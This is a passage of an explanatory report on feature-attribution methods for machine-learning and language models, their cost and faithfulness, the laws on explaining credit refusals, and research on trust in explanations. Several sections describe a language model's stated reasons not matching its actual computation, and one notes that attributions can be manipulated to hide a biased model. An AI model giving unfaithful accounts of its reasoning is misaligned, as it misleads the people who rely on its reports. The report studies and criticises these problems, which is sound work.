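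Cickovic and Serafino suggest grouping related inputs, such as everything about past credit behaviour, and reporting one score per group. They regard versions of SHAP that account for correlation as impractical for routine work, because these need either the joint distribution of all the inputs or a diagram of what causes what. Permutation importance is easier to fix. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* limits the shuffling so that the new rows stay closer to real ones, and its restricted versions were much better at identifying the inputs that mattered.

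### Baselines and disagreement between methods

Each single-decision score depends on what the applicant is compared with. The credit example used an average applicant, who scores 50. If the bank compared the same person with recently approved applicants, who might average 70, the shares would have to sum to −35 instead of −15, and any of the three could change. Both explanations would be correct, because each explains the gap from a different starting point.

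Integrated gradients depend on the baseline just as much. The formula multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline, so with a black baseline a black pixel always scores zero, even if the network recognises a penguin by its black back. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used a baseline that sets all the numbers representing the words to zero. They acknowledged that this isn't a valid input for a text network but found it worked well. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard, counting an attribution as faithful only if the model was trained on the kind of altered input the method uses.

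Two methods can also disagree when they use the same baseline. Suppose a model's output is the smaller of two inputs, as it might be for a loan that is only as safe as its weaker guarantor. Both inputs have a baseline of 0, and their actual values are 1 and 3. Sundararajan and colleagues calculate that integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one at every point between the baseline and the actual values, while Shapley values give each input half, because neither raises the output without the other. They concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

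Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They were concerned when methods named different top inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the raw numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

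Krishna and colleagues tested six methods on eight kinds of model, from logistic regression to image networks, and also found frequent disagreement. They showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the data scientists either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to choose. Running a second method is therefore useful as a warning, but a firm with no way to settle a conflict may just report whichever answer it likes.

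That matters most when the firm and the reader of the explanation have opposing interests. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) applied four methods to one prediction about a person's income, made by a gradient-boosted tree model with 12 inputs. SHAP gave a large share to the first input, while another method gave the most weight to the ninth. A lender that expects a complaint can choose the method, its settings and the reference data, so it has many ways to produce an explanation that contains nothing false but is hard to contest. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) showed that someone can also deceive deliberately, by building a clearly biased model that looks unbiased under feature attribution.

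A biased model can also look fair without any deception, because attribution only scores the inputs the model receives. Cickovic and Serafino mention the Apple Card, a credit card that in 2019 appeared to give women lower limits than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an input. If other inputs stand in for gender, an attribution will list those inputs, and a reviewer has to work out that they are linked to gender.

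### Finding gross errors

Attribution can still reveal that a model is relying on something absurd, even when it is a poor guide to whether income matters more than debt.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. All its training pictures of wolves had snow in the background, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without explanations and then with LIME highlighting the parts of each image that mattered to the prediction. At first, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change is large, though some of it may have come from looking at the pictures twice.

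In another of their examples, LIME helped debug a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and appeared almost only in the atheism group. On web pages about the same two subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3%. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning then used explanations to mark words that the classifier should ignore. After three rounds, which each took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, the resulting classifiers did much better on the web pages.

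Attribution has also exposed mistakes in neural networks. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms in a molecule received identical attribution scores in a chemistry network, even though they were bonded to different atoms. The cause was a flaw in the network's design. The researchers also found that a model that sorted questions by answer type used the name "charles" as a signal for a yes-or-no question.

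In each case the mistake was big enough to show up in a rough ranking, and a person could recognise it at once. But an engineer who sees nothing strange in the list has not shown that the model is sound, because important inputs can drop out of the top ten.

### The cost of explaining a language model

Computing exact Shapley values for a large language model is infeasible because the formula needs the model's output for every subset of the inputs, and $n$ inputs have $2^n$ subsets. Three inputs have eight subsets, and twenty have 1,048,576, which would take nearly three hours at 100 model runs a second. For a 300-word prompt, with each word as an input, the number of subsets has 91 digits.

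Some types of model have shortcuts, and decision trees allow exact SHAP values with a reasonable amount of computation. For a language model, the software has to draw random orderings of the input features and average the results. *TracLLM* (2025), which presents a method for finding the passages that led to a language model's answer, notes that this works poorly with few orderings and requires a great deal of computation with many, especially when the prompt is long.

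Suppose a support assistant answers a question from 100 passages of 200 tokens each, and the provider charges $1 per million input tokens. Ignoring the question itself and any discount for repeated text, the costs are:

| What the firm runs | Model runs | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original answer | 1 | 20,000 | $0.02 |
| Random removal of half the passages, 32 times | 32 | 320,000 | $0.32 |
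| Removal of each passage in turn | 100 | 1.98 million | $1.98 |
| Shapley values for passages, from 50 orderings | 5,000 | 50.5 million | $50.50 |
| Removal of each token in turn | 20,000 | 400 million | $400 |

A firm might pay $50 to investigate a serious complaint, but not to explain every two-cent answer. The costs in the table also depend heavily on the size of the pieces being scored. Scoring whole passages is about 200 times cheaper than scoring tokens, and probably more useful to a reader.

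A score may also reflect chance rather than the effect of removing a passage, because a language model's answers are partly random. *llmSHAP* (2025) compares ways of handling this. Storing one result for each subset and reusing it preserves the properties of Shapley values, but the explanation then depends on a single random answer per subset. Running each subset several times gives steadier scores but takes more computation, and the shares may no longer add up exactly.

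### Long answers and closed models

When an assistant writes a long answer, it isn't obvious which output to explain. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several candidates, including the score of each token, the probability of the whole answer and whether the answer is correct, and points out that the choice affects the result.

Attribution software commonly scores each part of a prompt by its effect on the probability of the answer the model gave. It feeds the same answer back in with that part of the prompt missing and measures how much less likely the answer has become. This gives one score per part, but the computation required can still grow with the length of the answer. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that, for one gradient-based method, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of output tokens. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026)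 attributes a whole response at once, giving positive scores to words that support it and negative scores to words that count against it. The scores are additive, so a firm can total them by sentence or passage.

Reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, are harder to explain this way. A figure in the prompt may affect the answer through several intermediate steps, so the answer may depend directly on the model's own text and hardly at all on the prompt itself. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence back through these steps. Its method was more faithful than attributing the answer straight to the prompt in all 40 comparisons on two question-answering datasets, by 11% on average. Those comparisons used Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, open models of about eight billion parameters. On mathematics problems, with models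 of three to eight billion parameters, the average gain was 16%. These tests did not measure whether the intermediate text gives the model's real reasons.

Many firms can reach their language model only through an API that takes in and returns text, so they can't compute gradients. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) adds that such services typically don't let customers get the probability of a given answer under a different prompt, which rules out the standard removal methods too.

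One way around this is to change the prompt and compare the resulting texts. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) applied this method to OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Its attributions scored 0.84, 0.88 and 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper also finds a correlation of 0.994 between these scores and the models' factual accuracy, and proposes attribution as an indicator of reliability, but three models provide far too little evidence for this.

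Another option is to attribute the output to fewer inputs. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) treats each part of a prompt about prices, such as the part on energy, as a single input that is either kept or replaced by an average value. Three such parts require only eight prompts, so computing exact Shapley values is practical even for a commercial model.

A firm can also use an open model as a stand-in to explain a closed model's output. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) tested this on the actions of AI agents. Two Granite models, with two and eight billion parameters, were much worse than Qwen3.5-9B at reproducing its actions, but their attribution scores better matched the sources that annotators had marked as relevant. However, a stand-in can do well on this test by finding good evidence that the acting model ignored.

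*AttriBoT* (2024) sets a better standard for stand-ins. It approximates the removal scores of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B using smaller models from the same families, and checks the results against the large models' own scores. A firm would most need a stand-in for a closed model, but it can't run this check on one.

### Removing passages and citing sources

For assistants that answer from documents, context attribution identifies which passages led to a statement instead of scoring individual words. *ContextCite* (2024) removes random sets of passages, measures how the probability of the statement changes, and fits a linear formula to the results, much as LIME does. It outperformed the methods it was compared with, even with only 32 removals.

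*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) estimates the effect of removing each passage to within an error $\varepsilon$, using a number of runs that is proportional to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ and does not depend on the number of passages. Reducing the error tenfold takes somewhat more than ten times as many runs. This error bound is mathematically guaranteed, which methods like ContextCite cannot offer, but the experiments used a model with only one billion parameters.

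Even an exact removal score can mislead. If two passages both state that the refund period is 30 days, removing either one alone barely changes the assistant's answer, so both score close to zero. Removing random sets of passages helps because some sets will include both. A passage may also score low because the model learned the fact in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that models can still produce plausible text from memory after the selected sentences are removed. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) interprets a below-average share of the total effect as a sign that the model already knew most of the passage's content. Under that interpretation, a low score doesn't mean that the passage is irrelevant or wrong.

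Many assistants have the model cite its sources instead of using feature attribution. This adds little cost and works through any API, and customers can click the link and read the passage. But the model may not have gotten a statement from the source it cites, and sometimes the source doesn't support the statement at all. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023) tested whether language models, including GPT-4, could check citations automatically, and found that all of them struggled with sources that contradicted the statement. A correct citation is enough for a customer who wants to verify a refund policy, but an engineer who wants to know why the assistant invented a policy will learn more from removing passages.

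Training can improve citations, and larger trained models cite more faithfully. *RSAT* (2026) trained models to link their answers about tables to the relevant parts of the table. The faithfulness score rose from 0.847 at about 1.5 billion parameters to 0.977 at seven to eight billion for the Qwen family, and from 0.480 to 0.972 for the Llama family. Most of Qwen's gain came by three billion, so a firm with this kind of task may not need a large model.

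### Attribution and model size

The most direct test of whether model size affects LIME used fairly small models. *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2024) tested four sizes of the language model DeBERTaV3, from 22 million to 304 million parameters, on classification tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each size, the researchers used LIME to explain 100 predictions from each of three datasets.

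Larger models were more accurate, but LIME's top words did not match the words people had highlighted any better. On one dataset, the overlap fell from 0.28 for the smallest model to 0.26 for the largest, and on another it stayed at 0.23. Faithfulness appeared to improve, because the largest model lost the most confidence on all three datasets when the researchers deleted the top words.

Heyen and colleagues suspect that LIME's explanations become less faithful as models get larger. The flat overlap with human highlights doesn't establish that, because a model can be right for reasons that people would not have highlighted. The deletion test can also give a faithful explanation a bad score, because deleting words from two unrelated sentences often leaves them unrelated. Highlighted words also can't express how one sentence bears on another, which is what the task asks the model to judge.

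Other early comparisons had mixed results. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022), adding layers to a text classifier made almost every method less faithful. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) found that the complexity of the data mattered more than the number of parameters. *Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores* (2024) compared Vicuna, with 13 billion parameters, with RoBERTa-large, with 355 million. Shapley sampling worked best for both, though the gaps between methods were wider for Vicuna. According to *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025), that comparison shows no clear effect of size, and the results depend mostly on the dataset and the method. The two models also differ in design and training, so comparing them could not isolate the effect of size.

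Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, tested larger models and had a better way of knowing which part of the input should score highly. In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the prompt. Their prompts contained examples that fitted two rules, plus a single example that showed which rule was correct. If "aa" becomes "aaaa", the rule could be to add two letters or to double them, but "vvv" becoming "vvvvv" shows that it is to add two. A good attribution method should give that example one of the top two scores.

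The study tested six models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and counted only questions that the models answered correctly. Removing each example in turn generally worked best, as expected for tasks designed around one decisive example. Gradient-based methods tended to do worse in larger models, while asking the model which example had been most informative tended to do better, especially on two of the six tasks. When the prompt contained more examples, however, gradient-based methods held steady or improved, and asking the model worked less well.

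It is unclear why gradients fare worse. A larger model's response may level off more often, but integrated gradients, which should cope with that, did worst of the gradient methods. Ye and colleagues suspect that the points it uses between an empty prompt and a full one no longer represent the same task. Removal also failed. Without the decisive example, the two-billion-parameter Gemma model defaulted to one particular rule. On one task it was still right 98% of the time when that rule happened to be correct, so removing the example changed little. Scores for the inputs cannot show this bias, which the model acquired in training.

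Other studies give some support to the finding that larger models are better at naming what influenced them. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) asked models which words mattered, then hid those words to see whether the answer changed. Faithfulness generally rose with model size, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was faithful on only some of the tasks. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked for counterfactuals instead and found that faithfulness rose by 11.9 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

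More recent work on computed scores has mostly used small models. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applied the same attribution method to versions of a model with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using questions that the smallest got wrong. In the larger versions, the prompt, and particularly its instructions, pushed more strongly against the wrong answer. The paper takes this as evidence that the larger models improved for the right reasons. The scores remained readable across this range, but the conclusion assumes that they were equally faithful at all three sizes, which is still in question.

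The largest Gemma model has 27 billion parameters, about a sixtieth as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so none of these trends can safely be extended to the largest models that firms now use. A firm can still test its own attribution tool with the design that Ye and colleagues used. It can plant a passage that it knows will decide the answer, confirm that the answer changes without it, and check whether the tool ranks that passage first.

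## Explaining automated decisions to meet legal requirements

In both the United States and the European Union, people can demand an explanation when a lender's model turns them down. The laws differ on what the explanation must contain, and none of them names SHAP or any other method. The main rules stood as follows in December 2026:

| Rule | Who explains to whom | What they must explain | Status |
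|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B (US) | Lender to applicant | The principal reasons for a refusal | In force |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 (EU) | Company making an automated decision to the person concerned, on request | How it used the person's data to reach the result | In force |
| AI Act, Article 13 (EU) | Supplier of a high-risk system to the company using it | How to interpret and use the output | From 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
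| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Company using a high-risk system to the person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Since 2 August 2026, but possibly not for existing systems |
| Model-risk guidance | Bank to its supervisor | The model's design, limits and performance | Varies by country |

### Adverse-action notices in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) is an anti-discrimination law that requires lenders to tell refused applicants why they were refused. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant. In the notice, the lender must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant did not reach the required score is not a sufficient reason.

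The official commentary on Regulation B suggests giving no more than four reasons for denying credit. These must be the factors that the lender actually used, even if the applicant can't see how a factor such as the age of a car relates to creditworthiness. But the lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can list "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short. A lawful notice can therefore contain much less information than a SHAP chart.

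The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, applied these rules to complex models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), telling lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from giving reasons. According to the law firm Cooley's note *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), if a model is so complex that the lender can't state the reason for a refusal, using the model may itself break the law. A footnote in the circular added that explanation methods applied after the fact only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which came close to making faithfulness a legal requirement.

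The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau gave general reasons, saying that nobody should rely on guidance that goes beyond the law and that it should reissue even lawful guidance only if needed to reduce the burden of compliance. The withdrawal didn't change ECOA or Regulation B, so lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons. But they no longer have an official statement on whether they must validate the SHAP scores behind those reasons.

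Another circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), covers the bureau's sample form, which has a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. Under the circular, a lender whose model refused someone because of their profession would probably break the law by ticking "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". This binds lenders whatever the circular's legal standing, because an appendix to Regulation B also forbids ticking the closest reason on the list when it isn't the real one.

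### From attribution scores to a letter

The commentary on Regulation B describes two ways to find the reasons for a scoring system's decision. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results.

Suppose a lender uses a simple scorecard with a pass mark of 60, and an applicant gets 47.

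| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 10 | 22 | 16 |
| Card balances relative to limits | 8 | 14 | 18 |
| Length of credit history | 9 | 13 | 11 |
| Income | 20 | 15 | 16 |
| **Total** | **47** | **64** | **61** |

Because this model only adds up points, the gap between the applicant's points and a comparison group's average on each factor equals the SHAP value for that group. Compared with all applicants, this person lost the most points on payment history (12), followed by card balances (6). Compared with applicants who barely passed, they lost the most on card balances (10), followed by payment history (6). The commentary allows either comparison, so two lenders with identical models could lawfully send the same person letters with different main reasons.

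A lender with a more complicated model has to take several steps to get from attribution scores to a letter, and each one can introduce an error:

1. **Establish what decided the case.** Many lenders combine a model with fixed rules, such as automatic refusal after a recent bankruptcy. If a rule caused the refusal, the lender must name that factor. Attribution scores for the model would explain a number that made no difference.
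2. **Choose a comparison group and compute the scores.** The choice can change the order, as in the example, and so can correlated inputs or random sampling.
3. **Combine related inputs.** Suppose the 12 points for payment history came from three inputs: recent late payments (5), the longest delay (4) and defaults (3). If the lender ranks them separately, card balances come first with 6.
4. **Rank the factors and cut the list.** The software drops factors that helped the applicant and keeps up to four that hurt. A model with hundreds of inputs may have spread the blame so thinly that the top four explain little of the refusal.
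5. **Put each factor into words.** Lenders usually do this with a table that links each input to a standard phrase, or reason code. If the applicant left the income field blank and the model treated the blank as zero, the table may produce "insufficient income" when the true reason is "income not provided".

The last of these errors matters a great deal to the applicant, who could have corrected it with one phone call. It is also hard to catch by checking the SHAP calculation, because the calculation would correctly give income a bad score.

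The finished letter might list card balances, payment history and length of credit history. Regulation B requires lenders to give reasons for the decision, but not to say what would change it, so the list is not advice on how to pass. The applicant would still fail if the points for card balances rose to 18, the average of those who just passed, because the total would be only 57. Raising the points for payment history to the average of all applicants would bring the total to 59, which is also too low.

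### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or the law authorises them. In the first two cases, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets the person request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

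Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, because it mentions such a right only in its introductory recitals, which are not binding. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) largely settled the question in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out that the refusal was puzzling because the customer's credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given the customer meaningful information, and another court then asked the CJEU what the company had to provide in practice.

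The CJEU held that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that they can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending a complex formula or an algorithm does not satisfy this, nor does a detailed description of every step. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result.

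In explainability terms, the court wants an explanation that is both faithful and comprehensible. The phrase "actually applied" rules out an explanation that is merely plausible, and the point about formulas rules out handing over the parameters. The court essentially suggests a counterfactual. A SHAP ranking might also help, but it would be incomplete in a case like this one. If the score was good, ranking its inputs could not explain how somebody had turned it into a refusal, which is what the customer needed to know.

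The company that computes a score may owe the explanation even if another company acts on the score. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A company also cannot refuse to explain a decision simply by citing trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains that an Austrian provision that generally denied access to trade secrets was therefore incompatible with EU law.

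### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires suppliers to make these systems transparent enough for the companies that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output. That qualification seems to allow a system with no explanation function, provided that users can still interpret its output.

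*Article 86*, in the same Commission text, gives people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output the right to ask the company that made the decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this covers decisions that a person made with the help of AI, but it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, has published an argument that the right may have limited practical effect because the GDPR overshadows it.

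It is hard to tell whether Article 86 is in force, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed only parts of the act. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13. For credit scoring and the other uses listed in the act's Annex III, the new date is 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter that was not postponed, so it falls under the general application date of 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not change that date.

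But the Omnibus also amended Article 111, a transitional rule. Under the new wording, the act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the requirements start only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts nearly every credit model in use today from Article 86 too. An applicant's lawyer could reply that the recitals present the exemption as relief for suppliers, who would otherwise have to recertify existing products, and that it was never meant to remove a customer's right to an explanation. For now, the GDPR gives a refused applicant a much safer basis for requesting an explanation.

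The content of an Article 86 explanation is also unsettled. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer federation BEUC, argues that the GDPR's definition carries over to the AI Act. It calls for EU guidelines to ensure that explanations are meaningful and that people can act on them.

### What legal experts thought of the explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) tested whether standard tools produce explanations that lawyers would accept under the GDPR. They contacted about thirty experts on AI and data protection law, nine of whom completed a questionnaire. They held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

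The experts played the part of a bank's in-house legal adviser. The bank used a random forest, which was right 81.5% of the time on German credit data, to refuse applicants it considered high-risk. Each expert saw a SHAP chart of the model's overall behaviour and two of three explanations of an individual refusal:

- a SHAP chart for that applicant;
- counterfactuals from a tool called DiCE, shown as a table of altered applications that the model would have approved;
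- a pair of if-then rules from a tool called LORE, one for the refusal and one for a different outcome.

They judged these explanations for two applicants the model had classed as high-risk, one correctly and one incorrectly.

Overall, the experts found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. The chart of overall behaviour did worst because it contained nothing about the applicant. Opinions on the individual SHAP chart ranged from "somewhat useful" to "too difficult for me". The experts disagreed most about the rules, and some wanted to know what would happen if the applicant's other circumstances changed.

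The experts rated the counterfactuals slightly higher, and a small majority thought they would help a customer contest the decision. However, the experts did not consider either the counterfactuals or the individual SHAP chart adequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. One said that counterfactuals seemed a great way to make a customer happy, but could not see how they would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. This is a serious weakness in the kind of explanation that the CJEU later suggested.

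The experts preferred explanations of the individual decision to explanations of the whole model, though some wanted both. They wanted plain text alongside the charts, and one interviewee proposed a short explanation that people could click for more detail. Several also wanted a justification for the decision. An attribution score shows that the length of someone's employment counted against them, but not why the bank is entitled to consider it. One interviewee disagreed, arguing that explanations are meant to help people understand what caused a decision, not to establish that it was lawful.

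The study collected only nine questionnaires, four of which covered the LORE rules, so it is too small to rank the methods reliably. The experts also saw charts and tables much like those the software produces, with short descriptions, and a bank could write explanations that are easier to read. But the bank would still have to add the missing justification itself.

### The supervisors' dilemma

Bank supervisors ask for a different kind of explanation in their guidance on model risk, the risk of losses or bad decisions from faulty or misused models. This guidance covers a model's whole life. The US guidance SR 11-7, published in 2011, called for documentation detailed enough that someone unfamiliar with a model could understand how it works, and for "effective challenge" by people independent of its developers. In the UK, principles from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the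 Bank of England that supervises banks, have applied since May 2024 and suggest that banks consider a model's explainability when deciding how closely to scrutinise it. Canada's updated guideline, which explicitly covers AI, takes effect in May 2027.

In a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that much of the existing guidance does not mention explainability. Explainability is still an implicit requirement, because a bank can hardly document, validate and monitor a model it doesn't understand. Banks would struggle to meet this requirement with complex AI models, and even more so with models from outside suppliers.

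If supervisors apply the guidance strictly, they may keep out models that predict defaults better than the ones banks use now, which would not make banks safer. If they relax it, banks may satisfy them with SHAP charts that look reassuring but don't match how the model works.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let banks use models that perform better but are harder to explain, provided that the banks assess the risks and add safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict complex AI to certain kinds of lending, or set a floor on the capital requirement a model can produce. A floor is a better safeguard than a weak explanation because it limits the damage from an error that nobody can find. But requiring a bank to hold more capital does little for an applicant it wrongly refuses.

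### Should high-stakes decisions require simple models?

Another option is to forbid models that need a separate explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in a 2019 article. Rudin argued that an explanation of a black box can't be completely faithful, because a completely faithful one would be equivalent to the model and the lender could use it instead. A lender that scores applicants with a readable model can take its reasons directly from the calculation. Rudin also disputed that readable models are much less accurate when the data is a table of meaningful inputs. In a US dataset, three if-then rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use. One of Rudin's proposals was to ban black boxes from high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally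 well.

The usual argument against relying on readable models is that sometimes none performs as well. For a lender with a million applications a year, a loss of one percentage point in accuracy means 10,000 more wrong decisions. Some of those would be refusals of people who could have repaid, and a clear explanation does little to help someone wrongly refused credit. A readable model can also have unreadable inputs, for example if a neural network has condensed a customer's bank transactions into a single "spending risk" figure.

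Rudin's argument is stronger for ordinary credit scoring, where the inputs are few and named and the law requires specific reasons. A lender that wants to use a neural network should have to show how much more accurate it is than the best readable model, and the proposed ban would require little more than that. Still, readable models prevent only some of the errors that can occur in producing a letter. The scorecard above was fully readable, but its main reason still depended on the comparison group.

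### What the rules imply for language models

None of these rules prohibits a lender from using a language model to make or support a credit decision. How hard the rules are to satisfy depends on how the lender uses the model.

A lender might have a language model read bank statements and extract figures such as monthly income, which then go into a scorecard. The reasons for the lender's decision come from the scorecard, so the lender can give them in the usual way. If the language model misread a statement, those reasons will be wrong, and attribution on the scorecard can't reveal the error. The lender needs to keep the extracted figures and let the applicant check them.

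Explaining a refusal is much harder if the language model itself recommends it after reading the whole file. Attribution can be expensive, and many suppliers don't provide the access it needs. A lender can instead ask the model for its reasons. The model will produce four fluent ones that fit into a letter, but they may not match how it reached its recommendation, just as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds numbers didn't match its actual computation. Regulation B requires lenders to disclose the factors actually used, and the CJEU requires them to explain the principles actually applied. A lender that hasn't tested the model's stated reasons, for example by changing the relevant fact and running the application again, has little basis for claiming that it meets either standard.

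The AI Act's interpretability requirement can be harder to meet for companies that build on someone else's model. If a bank turns a general-purpose language model into a credit-scoring system, Article 25 treats the bank as the system's supplier. From December 2027, the bank would have to make the system interpretable, even though it may have access to the underlying model only through an API.

These laws do not give customers a right to an account of the model's internals, such as its neurons or activations. Under the CJEU ruling, a description of every step would fail because it would be unintelligible. Authorities can ask for more than customers can. The AI Act requires technical documentation that describes a high-risk system's general logic and main design choices. The AI Omnibus also lets the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, order companies under its supervision to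 provide access to their systems and explain them. That power covers systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions that include some systems from financial institutions. The regulation does not specify what such an explanation must contain, so a developer might provide test results and documentation without describing the network's internal computations.

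## Whether explanations earn customers' trust and improve their decisions

Companies often explain AI outputs even when no law requires it, because they hope customers will trust the system more. More than half of the practitioners Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed had this goal. In experiments, explanations tend to make people somewhat more trusting and more likely to follow an AI system's advice. Whether people make better decisions depends on how often the advice is right and whether the explanation gives them something they can check.

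### Trust, reliance and decisions

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire, for example by asking people to rate their confidence in a system from 1 to 7. Reliance is a behaviour, which researchers can observe by checking whether people follow the system's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't trust much.

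Reliance is appropriate when people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. A customer can make better decisions by relying on an assistant less. Suppose an assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A customer who accepts every answer also gets 80 right. A customer who accepts 72 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones gets 84 right, because rejecting the other 12 wrong answers gives the correct ones.

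More generally, suppose the assistant is right with probability $p$, and people accept a share $a$ of its right answers and a share $b$ of its wrong ones. The share of their final answers that are right is then

$$pa + (1-p)(1-b)$$

An explanation that raises $a$ and $b$ equally improves decisions if the assistant is right more than half the time, and makes them worse otherwise.

For numerical advice, researchers often use a measure called weight of advice. It compares a person's first estimate $u_1$ with their revised estimate $u_2$ after seeing the model's prediction $m$:

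$$\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Someone who first guesses \$800,000, sees a prediction of \$1,000,000 and moves to \$900,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

### Stated trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a weak correlation, about 0.20, between explainability and trust. If that figure is right, explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The correlation doesn't establish that explanations cause trust, since people who already trust a system may be more likely to call it explainable. Most of the studies measured trust by questionnaire, and most concerned AI that doesn't generate text or images. Deep neural networks featured in 25 studies and decision trees in 20.

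The effect of an explanation also depends on how it is presented. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a 2026 review, covers 20 papers on explainability. In several, heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the model's output, increased trust in complex visual tasks. In others, explanations slowed people down or didn't increase trust, and seeing several kinds at once was mentally tiring.

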